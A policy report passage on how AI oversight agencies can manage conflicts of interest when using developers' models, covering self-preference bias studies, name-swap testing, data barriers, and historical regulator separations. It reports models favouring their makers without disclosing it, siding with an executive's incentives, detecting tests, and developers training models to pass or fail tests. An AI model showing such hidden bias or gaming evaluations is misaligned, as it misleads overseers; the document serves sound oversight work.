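An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an agency's work. The researchers asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the researchers labelled them at random as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased grader would pick each label 25 percent of the time.

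On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the Claude Opus 3 label in 37 percent of cases and the label of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26 percent. This might only reflect a higher estimate of Opus 3's mathematical ability. But Claude Code also favoured Opus 3 on everyday questions, even though the model behind it, when asked directly, rated Opus 3 below GPT-4o on them. OpenAI's Codex favoured GPT-4o on the everyday questions but showed no preference between the two on the proofs.

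The agents never mentioned in their visible messages that the labels might have affected their choices, so an official reading those messages would have had no warning. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both Claude Code and Codex. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked only for Claude Code. An agency should therefore remove the names itself where it can, rather than ask the model to be fair.

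Betley and colleagues also asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse within five years, mentioning that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability 5 to 8 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was another developer. OpenAI's models showed almost no difference of this kind, and Google's Gemini gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google. The researchers had developed most of their tasks using Claude models, so these results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

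The way staff access a model can change the result too. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match flattering and unflattering words with its own name or Gemini's. On the ChatGPT website, 98 percent of its answers favoured its own name. Through the programming interface (API), the figure was 53 percent, no different from chance. The API gave the model no standing instruction saying which model it was, and the preference returned when the researchers added one.

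In the same study, models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots that were each linked to a model. They favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6 percent of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased only reduced the rate to 64.9 percent. Although the models are now old, an agency should still test a model with the same interface and instructions that its staff use.

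A company could also make its model loyal on purpose, and Finke and Casper's experiments can't show whether any company has done so.

### Testing a model by swapping names

An agency can test a model for favouritism using its own files, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the example agency wants to know whether A's model rates A's incidents too leniently when it classifies incidents as serious or minor.

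1. Collect 400 incident reports, preferably unpublished ones that the model couldn't have seen in training.
2. Make two copies of each report, one naming A and the other naming B. Change product names, executives' names and web addresses to match.
3. Give the model each copy in a separate session, using the version and instructions that staff normally use.
4. Count the pairs in which the two ratings differ, and note which company got the milder rating.

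Suppose the ratings match in 360 pairs and differ in 40, with A getting the milder rating in 28 of the 40 and B in 12. The calculation uses only those 40, because the matching pairs can't show which company the model favours. If the name made no difference, each of the 40 results would be like a fair coin toss.

Forty tosses can come out in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1,099.5 billion. About 9.12 billion of those contain 12 or fewer results against A:

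9.12 billion ÷ 1,099.5 billion = 0.83 percent

A split just as uneven in B's favour would also have been surprising, so the agency doubles the figure. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, 1.7 percent of the time, which is fairly strong evidence that the name affects the ratings.

The agency also needs to know how large the effect is. A gained 28 ratings and lost 12, a net gain of 16 in 400, or 4 percent. With this sample size, the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 percent. A smaller test would be much less informative. With 100 reports and the same proportions, 10 pairs would differ and split 7 to 3, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 34 percent of the time.

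Even a clear result doesn't prove that the model favours A because A made it. A may have a better reputation in the text the model learned from. In Betley and colleagues' grading experiment, a Qwen model favoured answers with Anthropic labels, though Anthropic didn't make it. The agency should run the same reports through B's model. If that model also favours A by about 4 percent, reputation is the likelier cause, but if it favours B, it is likelier that each model favours its own maker. Either bias is a problem for the agency, but barring A's model from cases about A would solve it only if the model favours A because A made it.

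### What the test misses

The test can miss omissions because it measures only the rating. A model could rate both copies of a report as serious and still leave A's late response out of one summary. Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models for research relevant to a job offer. Users could read one paper as a reason to take a less interesting job, and Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. To catch omissions, staff could list the five most important facts in each report beforehand and count how many appear in each summary.

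Bias in the choice of topics is harder to test for. If the agency asks A's model which dangers to test for next year, the model might list areas where A's products do well, and the request contains no company name to swap. The agency could put the same request to several models and to outside experts, then look for dangers missing from the list from A's model.

The model may also detect the swap. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models said the user might be testing them, and all of these answers were about events after the models' training data ended. A swapped report is partly false, and a model that flags it as a fabrication may rate it as minor for that reason. Using unpublished reports reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

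Swapping A's name for B's also can't reveal leniency towards the whole industry, because both copies would benefit equally. It wouldn't reveal a bias towards the agency's own boss either. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight advanced models in 5,757 trials on investment recommendations for a fictional company. The models' recommendations favoured the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even though the executive's pay had no bearing on the investment's merits. If a director wants a quick approval for A, staff shouldn't mention that in the prompt.

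### Deciding which model to use for each matter

The simplest rule is to bar a developer's model from matters about that developer. The example agency would keep A's model out of the same 40 matters a year that an engineer on leave from A would have to recuse themselves from, or out of all 100 on the stricter view. Staff would then have to learn and maintain a second system, or handle those matters without a model.

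Replacing A's model with B's isn't a complete solution, since B could gain from a harsh report on A. The agency could run two rival models, say B's and C's, and have a person review any complaint on which they disagree. If the models disagreed on 200 of the 2,500 complaints about A and each took 15 minutes to review, this would take 50 hours of staff time a year, and the agency would also pay a second set of fees. Reading all 2,500 at the same pace would take 625 hours. However, the two models could agree because they share a bias, especially one in favour of the industry.

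Running a model on its own computers gives an agency more control and limits what the supplier can see. The agency would have to pay for the machines and engineers, and might have to accept a less capable model. A downloadable model may still favor its developer. Finke and Casper found a group of models partial to OpenAI, and that group included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. An agency should test such a model before relying on it.

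Whatever model it uses, the agency should fix the version for the length of a project. Otherwise the supplier could update the model halfway through, and the earlier test results might no longer apply. A fixed version will fall behind newer ones, which may be more capable and less biased. The agency can switch to a new version between projects, after repeating the test.

People should still draft the findings, because findings leave the most room for choice about what to include and how serious it sounds. If writing without a model takes two extra days for each of the example agency's 100 matters, the agency needs 200 more working days a year, or nearly one full-time post out of 40. That is a lot of staff time, but possible. Officials at a larger agency that is short of staff may disagree. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a person involved "untenable" after staff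 cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Having a person review a model's draft saves time only if the review is quick, and a quick review may miss a great deal. A reviewer can spot a false statement in a draft fairly easily, but has to go back to the files to notice what's missing. DOGE proposed allowing 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, according to Notice & Comment. Ascher suggests not using a model when checking its work properly would take as long as doing the work without it.

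For the example agency, these choices might lead to the following rules:

| Matter | Which model may help | Who writes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about A | Two of B's, C's and D's models, with names removed where possible | A person |
| A comparison of all four developers, or a rule for all of them | Only a model the agency runs itself and has tested | A person |
| Grading a test with fixed answers | None, if ordinary software can compare the answers | A person |
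| Travel bookings and other work unrelated to developers | Any approved model | Not applicable |

### The comparison with human reviewers

Supporters of using models can reply that people are biased too. SEC review teams, for example, flagged errors roughly half as often when a member had worked for the company's auditor. That gap looks larger than most of the effects in the model studies, although those studies measured different things.

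A model is also much easier to test than a human reviewer. A person who saw 400 pairs of nearly identical reports would soon realise it was a test, and would remember the first copy when reading the second. A model can rate all 800 copies in separate sessions, and the agency can repeat the test later. Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once anyway, since differences between the answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. An agency could also choose a model that shows no bias towards its maker. In Finke and Casper's study, the models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed none.

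This is a strong argument for using a well-tested model to sort complaints, where the agency can define the judgement precisely and repeat it thousands of times. The argument is much weaker for drafting findings, because nobody has a reliable test for everything a draft might leave out. A human author can also explain to a director, a court or developer B why a finding omits something, and bear the consequences if the explanation is false.

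## Limiting the data each side can see

When officials at the example agency use developer A's model, everything they type may pass through A's computers, so A may learn too much about its rivals and the agency's plans. A also sends the agency confidential material, such as unreleased models and the results of its own tests, but the agency may learn only what A wants it to know.

### What a developer could learn

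| Information | How it might reach A | What A could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' confidential submissions | An engineer on leave from A opens a shared folder | Knowledge of B's unreleased model, its faults and its launch date |
| Unreleased test questions | The agency tests A's model on A's servers | A higher score without a safer model |
| Draft rules | An official asks A's model to tidy the wording | Time to lobby or change products before rivals know |
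| Enforcement plans | An official asks A's model to summarise a case file | Time to prepare a defence before the agency makes contact |
| Officials' everyday queries | Staff use A's model for office work | A picture of what worries the agency |

Purchasing law treats seeing a rival's secrets as unequal access to information, but a developer that saw them would benefit even if no contract were at stake. Officials' queries are easy to overlook because they don't look like confidential documents, but an official who asks thirty questions in a week about one kind of cyberattack may reveal the subject of the agency's next test.

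Test questions are hard to protect because developers usually run their most advanced models on their own servers, so a tester has to send the developer each question to get an answer. Unless the developer deletes the question, or the agency runs the model on computers whose data the developer can't read, the question may stop being secret the first time the agency uses it.

### How leaked questions raise a score

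Suppose the invented agency tests whether A's model refuses dangerous requests, and the model would refuse 70 of the 100 in the test. A sees 20 of them in advance and trains the model to refuse all 20. If those 20 are typical, the model would have refused 14 of them anyway. It still refuses 56 of the other 80, so its score is:

20 + 56 = 76

The score has risen by six points, but the model still complies with 30 percent of dangerous requests it hasn't seen. If the pass mark is 75, the leak has turned a fail into a pass. The effect also depends on which questions leak. The score stays at 70 if the model would have refused all 20 anyway, and rises to 90 if it would have complied with all of them.

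A score of 76 wouldn't look suspicious, because a model that refuses 70 percent of such requests would usually score between about 61 and 79 on a fresh set of 100 by chance. The agency would learn more from the 20 leaked questions alone, since the same model would pass all 20 by luck less than once in 1,000 attempts. But the agency can make that check only if it knows which questions A saw.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests that measure dangerous abilities. If the developer had the questions in advance, it could train its model to fail them. Britain's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

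### What a developer chooses to show

The material that A sends the agency can mislead without containing a false statement:

- **Model access.** A may supply a version that differs from the one it releases, or limit how many requests testers can make. If a model fails once in every 1,000 requests, testers who can make only 500 have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure.
- **Internal results.** A may run a test five times and send only the best result.
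- **Incident records.** A decides what counts as an incident, and may describe a serious failure as a customer complaint.

An agency that relies on this selection is vulnerable to information capture. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the American and British testing bodies run their own tests, though only on the unreleased models that developers agree to show them.

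Another government can also interrupt an agency's access to models. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, then reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

### Grok and the DOGE team

Elon Musk's DOGE team reportedly used Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, to analyse government data. Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) cited three people familiar with the matter.

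One of the three described a customised version of Grok that DOGE staff queried and used to prepare reports, according to the fuller text in InnovationAus' *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. The other two said DOGE staff had told Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department hadn't approved it. Reuters couldn't determine which data went into Grok, how DOGE had set it up or whether the government would have had to pay.

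Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Reuters that Musk, a special government employee, could have broken the criminal conflict-of-interest law (Section 208) if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If staff promoted Grok on their own to please him, Painter thought that would be an ethical problem but not a violation.

Five specialists in technology and government ethics said the arrangement could violate security and privacy laws if the data was sensitive or confidential. In Reuters' account, they didn't name a specific statute, but the obvious candidate is the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, except in listed cases. The specialists also warned that xAI could use the data to train Grok or to gain an advantage over other suppliers. At the time, xAI said on its website that it might monitor Grok users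 for "specific business purposes."

A Homeland Security spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular product. The Pentagon said nobody had "directed" its DOGE team to use any AI tool, including Grok. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond to Reuters.

A congressional letter published by Rep. Beyer's office cited a related report that a DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX, another Musk company, had built a Grok-based assistant for colleagues and hosted it on a private website. If so, officials' queries may have gone through a system the government didn't control. The staffer's own conflict is less clear, because xAI and SpaceX were still separate companies at the time.

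Later inquiries have established little about Grok. GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026) covered six agencies. Four reported giving DOGE teams access to more than 23 systems but gave GAO too little information to establish the extent of that access. The other two didn't tell GAO which systems DOGE could enter. Two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*). The audit examined access and security rules, so even full answers might not have shown whether anyone copied data into an AI model.

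GAO had more success at the Treasury's payments bureau, where it found that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly because of weak controls. By September 2026 the bureau hadn't carried out any of GAO's six recommendations.

A whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board alleged on 14 April 2025 that DOGE had entered systems and possibly removed sensitive data. GAO found no evidence of access from 16 April to 25 July, but its review excluded the earlier period, which the board's inspector general was investigating. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) quotes a Wired report that the agency had deleted records that would have shown any access.

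Newhouse (2026) reports in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* that GAO also couldn't verify that all DOGE employees had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest. The White House said the employees had received ethics training but wouldn't give GAO the records, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*.

The central allegation about Grok therefore remains unproved. Without better records, neither critics nor officials can show whether xAI received protected data.

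### Keeping the agency's information from developers

An agency can start by sorting its data into classes and deciding which people and models may handle each. Under a simple version of this in 2024, Homeland Security let staff use commercial chatbots for non-sensitive data and the department's own chatbot for more sensitive material. In May 2025 the department shut off the commercial tools because it suspected workers of using them with sensitive data, according to two of Reuters' sources. Agencies that rely on staff to remember such rules also need technical blocks to enforce them.

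The example agency might use these classes:

| Class | Examples | Who can open it | Which models may process it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Published reports, travel plans | All staff | Any approved model |
| Internal | Draft rules, meeting notes | Staff with no tie to a developer | One that the agency runs itself |
| Company secrets | B's submissions | Testers assigned to B | One that the agency runs itself |
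| Restricted | Unused test questions, enforcement plans | A few named people | None, apart from a model under test |

These classes support an information barrier, a set of rules and technical controls that keeps one team's data from reaching another. Each account should open only the files its user needs. The engineer on leave from A is a difficult case because someone who maintains the computers can often open every file on them. The agency could encrypt everything above the open class and give the keys to someone other than the engineer.

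A also needs a barrier between the staff who support the agency's tests and the staff who train A's models. The agency can't monitor conversations in A's offices, so it should give the support staff as little confidential material as possible.

The contract should ban both training on the agency's data and keeping it. If it bans only training, A's employees could still read stored queries. The agency might write:

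> A will not use the agency's inputs, or the model's answers to them, to train or improve any product. A will delete both within 24 hours. A's staff will not read them except to repair a fault that the agency has reported, and A will tell the agency the same day what they read.

The agency can partly check the training ban with decoys. A tester invents a chemical, makes up a fact about it and types both into A's model from a single account. If one of A's later models can state the fact, the data probably leaked from that account. If it can't, A may have kept its promise, or it may have trained on the text without the model retaining something so short.

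The agency should keep its own log of who opened each file and which questions went to which developer. Neither the people recorded in the log nor the system administrators should be able to delete entries, because they could erase the records an auditor would later need.

A private test set, which only the agency's testers can see, protects questions until their first use, after which the agency has to replace them. Suppose it tests all four developers' models four times a year with 100 questions, and each question takes two hours to write. Replacing the questions after every test would take 3,200 hours a year, or the work of nearly two full-time employees. Testing the four models in the same week and then replacing the questions would take only 800 hours a year.

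Developers release models at different times, so the cheaper schedule would delay some models. New questions may also be easier or harder than old ones, so before comparing scores from different years, the agency should run one unchanged model on both sets of questions.

Software may eventually reduce the need to trust either side. In March 2026 the American testing centre agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to run tests while keeping the model, data or questions confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). One party would run an approved calculation on another's material and receive only the result. The agreement is for research, and the method is not yet a proven safeguard for the most advanced models.

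### Asking for records that a developer didn't offer

The European Commission can demand documents from developers by law. A testing body that depends on voluntary cooperation has to negotiate the right to request documents before testing starts, when it still has leverage because it can decline to give the model a public result.

The agency should ask the developer for a numbered list of every relevant test and incident, including unfinished tests, and then choose which records to read. Suppose the developer has 50 incident records, five of them serious. If the developer chooses ten to send, it can leave out all five. If the agency picks ten at random, it has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one serious incident, and if it picks 20, the chance rises to 93 percent.

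Random selection doesn't help if A leaves incidents off the list. The agency could ask a senior employee of A to sign a statement that the list is complete, and could compare the list with user complaints and press reports. Even one known incident missing from the list would be a good reason to ask for A's original records.

### What the agreements cover

The British government has published some of its terms with AI developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed, gives the AI Security Institute priority technical access to the company's most advanced models. The two sides also exchange more technical information about the models' capabilities and risks. The memorandum lasts 36 months and isn't legally binding.

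Its data clause requires both sides to follow privacy law and to sign a separate agreement before processing personal data. It also rules out any advantage for Google DeepMind in government purchasing. It has no terms on test questions, on keeping the AI Security Institute's queries or training on them, or on demanding records, though other documents may cover these. According to the institute, a separate research memorandum gives the two organisations shared access to data and ideas. This sharing makes clear limits on test questions more important.

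Less information is public in the United States. The testing centre's announcement of its May 2026 agreements includes no rules for what either side may keep. NIST says officials from several agencies regularly give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so any rules would need to cover them too.

NIST can publish detailed data terms, as it did for another AI evaluation project. Its *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* says that contractors will receive the evaluation logs and remove information that identifies people. That agreement covers non-proprietary data, which is easier to write about openly than an unreleased model. But NIST could publish rules on deleting data and using it for training without revealing anything about the model.

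The White House has kept its testing rules secret. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined to produce the key documents.

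Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an unsigned blog post, summarises the government's list of the records it withheld. Most of the records are messages to developers naming partners who may use a model before release. The government said it had drawn the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

A rival would find those lists very useful, so there is a good case for withholding them. The government also withheld the seven-page framework, partly on national security grounds. The case for that is weaker, because the government could remove sensitive technical details and still publish the rules on who sees a developer's data and how long they may keep it.

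### When barriers weaken a test

Strict barriers can deprive testers of help they need. A model's score depends partly on its instructions, tools and settings, and its developer usually knows best how to choose them. Suppose the example agency's testers get A's model to complete 40 of 100 cyberattack tasks on their own and 60 with A's advice. If the agency's threshold for danger is 50, testers working alone would wrongly conclude that the model is below it.

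When British testers looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, the company gave them prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of its safety-monitoring models so that they could find weaknesses faster. The AI Security Institute said such access had benefited its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. But the institute and the companies all had reasons to praise the partnership, and their statements don't measure how much the testers would have missed without this access.

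The help also gives a developer some influence over the result. In the cyberattack example, A would have to help the testers prove that its own model is dangerous, so it might hold back its best advice. The agency could ask an independent laboratory to try to beat the score the testers got with A's advice.

The agency can get much of A's help without revealing the real test. A's engineers can demonstrate the best settings on practice questions, and the testers can then run the private questions without them. Afterwards, the agency can show A the questions it is about to retire and ask whether a technical fault explains any failures. If A finds one, the testers can fix it and repeat the test with questions that A hasn't seen.

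## Separating oversight from purchasing, promotion and political direction

A testing agency can keep its questions secret from developer A and still publish a misleading result about A's model. Suppose the agency belongs to a department that also buys A's model and promotes the country's AI companies abroad, and the department's minister approves every report. A finding that A's model is dangerous would embarrass the buyers, weaken the promotion campaign and cause trouble for the minister. Recusal can't remove a conflict that the whole department has, so the government has to give these jobs to different people. How well this works depends on how independent those people are of one another.

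### Five degrees of separation

From weakest to strongest, a government can separate oversight from its other work in five ways:

| Separation | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different teams | Testers judging a model that they chose to buy | One manager runs both teams and can favour either |
| Different managers | A purchasing or promotion manager's power over testers' work and careers | The head of the agency has both duties and settles disputes |
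| Different budgets | The threat of quietly moving the testers' money to other work | Whoever sets the testing budget can still cut it |
| A different agency | A head who must also buy from the industry or promote it | A minister can dismiss the head or hold back a report |
| A legally protected head | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Dependence on lawmakers for money and on developers for facts |

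Suppose the department spends $210 million a year on AI, and the example agency gets $10 million of it. If the minister can move money freely, halving the agency's budget means shifting $5 million, or 2.4 percent of the total, and few outsiders would notice. If the legislature approves the agency's $10 million as a separate budget item, the minister has to ask for the cut in public.

Testers may want jobs at A even under a protected head, so an agency needs the earlier safeguards as well. Separation also has a drawback, because the further testers are from the officials who make decisions about AI, the more easily those officials can ignore them.

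### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran its development work, and gave them their own director. But the director and the general manager both reported to the commissioners, who were still responsible for both promotion and safety.

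Critics kept complaining that the Atomic Energy Commission was too lenient with the nuclear industry. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories expressed doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over development.

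Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) removed the formal conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but old habits remained. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that October that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This isn't very surprising, because the NRC had started with the AEC's regulatory staff. We can't tell from one accident whether the AEC would have done worse.

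The 1974 law also protects the NRC's commissioners by allowing the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said there was no cause. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed Trump to keep members of two other protected boards out of office while they sued. American legislators therefore can't assume that a similar clause would protect the head of an AI regulator.

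### Splitting the offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous spill. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office.

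The safety bureau began work in October 2011 with its own director, but that director and the head of the leasing bureau reported to the same assistant secretary. In January 2011, the national commission on the spill had asked for a more independent safety agency, whose head would serve a fixed term so that a new administration couldn't simply replace them.

Reorganisation didn't quickly change how the inspectors worked. In 2016 the GAO found that the safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement procedures from before the disaster. Splitting the agency also couldn't deal with inspectors' personal conflicts of interest. In 2010 the department's inspector general had reported that one inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, a conflict that recusal would have dealt with.

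### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead put part of its oversight inside the companies. It has long let manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. From 2009, Boeing could choose and manage these employees, under FAA supervision.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with FAA authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

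In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with authority delegated by the FAA, 39 percent of those who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. Boeing had also given the FAA's own engineers an incomplete account of MCAS, so delegation wasn't the only failure.

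Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, which formally removed the conflict with its duty to oversee safety. After the 737 MAX crashes, a law of December 2020 required the FAA to approve each employee Boeing chose to do certification work on the agency's behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. In November 2019, the FAA also took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025, in alternating weeks.

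An AI agency that accepts developer A's own test results without repeating the tests has a similar arrangement. An engineer on leave from A is in a better position than Boeing's employees were, because the agency assigns the work, but A still controls the engineer's career.

### Two examiners for the same bank

In these cases, the agencies' structure, laws and leaders all changed after a disaster, as did the public attention they received, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of structure. A cleaner test would send two overseers from different institutional settings to the same company to apply the same rules.

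American banking comes close to that. Since the 1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They give each bank a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

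| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 downgrades for each one by a state examiner. Among banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, the ratio was 73 to 27, or about 2.7. Federal and state examiners took turns on a set schedule, so federal examiners weren't simply arriving when banks were in trouble. The gap was widest in the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

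The softer ratings seem to have done harm. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks couldn't repay the government aid they took in the financial crisis. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn to inspect them, which suggests that those examiners were finding real problems earlier, not just being harsh.

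Industry influence may not explain why state examiners were softer. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues partly blamed industry capture in a 2012 draft, but their 2013 version found no support for the revolving door as a cause. The main reasons were that state examiners cared about the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect, and that they had less money and expertise.

The comparison covers mostly smaller banks that were in good condition at their last examination, so the percentages won't carry over to AI, but the mechanism might. CAISI, the American AI testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that this mission could conflict with the centre's work on safety. Officials there could be slow to report a fault in an important American product even if no developer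 asked them to delay.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

CAISI lost much of its independence from the White House in 2026 without any change in the law. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that around April, the month Collin Burns lost his job as director, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

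On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

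By 9 June, officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, links the pause to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to keep attack methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model's overall result. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible."

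The centre still published some of its work. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited this assessment but complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

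When an overseer can't publish its findings, a developer can describe them instead. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models that summer and lifted them after about two weeks. The Daily Signal quotes Anthropic as saying that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but the public had no report from the centre to compare it with.

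Director Chris Fall resigned in July, leaving the centre without a permanent head. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters.

On 8 November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News also said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who wouldn't be named, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a transfer, because on paper the staff still work for the Commerce Department and outsiders can't tell who may give them instructions or whether anyone has.

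### The case for moving closer to the White House

Critics told the Associated Press they feared someone could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but that isn't very reassuring, because so few reports come out that outsiders would have little chance of spotting one.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre lacked influence where it was. Transformer reports that it was only peripherally involved in the decision on Anthropic's export controls, although it had apparently tested one of the models days earlier. White House and cabinet officials were among those who competed to shape that decision, and the centre's testers might be heard if they worked near those officials.

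Britain offers some evidence that an oversight body gains influence from being close to political leaders. Jade Leung, one of the AI Security Institute's leaders, has also advised the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart, according to Transformer. But the British institute also has far more money and staff, so its closeness to the prime minister may not be the main reason.

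The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the centre's budget. In June the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, twice what it received in each of the previous three years. Kratsios told the committee in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. So the centre had support from both parties and from the White House before anyone reported a plan to move its officials.

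### Political control is different from capture

Unlike capture, political control comes from elected leaders or their staff, who may use it against the industry's wishes. The 2026 changes to the centre look mostly like political control. OpenAI had asked the government to strengthen the centre a week before news of the pause, and Anthropic faced export controls. It would be hard to show that developers intended and caused these changes.

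Political control can still make industry influence easier. A developer has to mislead or win over many people if 40 testers follow a fixed procedure and publish the result, but it has to persuade only one if a single adviser approves each report. Transformer reported that several business leaders and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were among those trying to influence the decision on Anthropic's models.

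Elected officials may give an agency some instructions. Suppose the example agency treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least 50 of 100 cyberattack tasks, and A's model completes 60. The minister may delay the report for a month while A fixes the fault, or decide that the country should accept the risk and defend that choice in public. But the minister shouldn't be able to change the score to 45, or raise the threshold to 65 after seeing the result.

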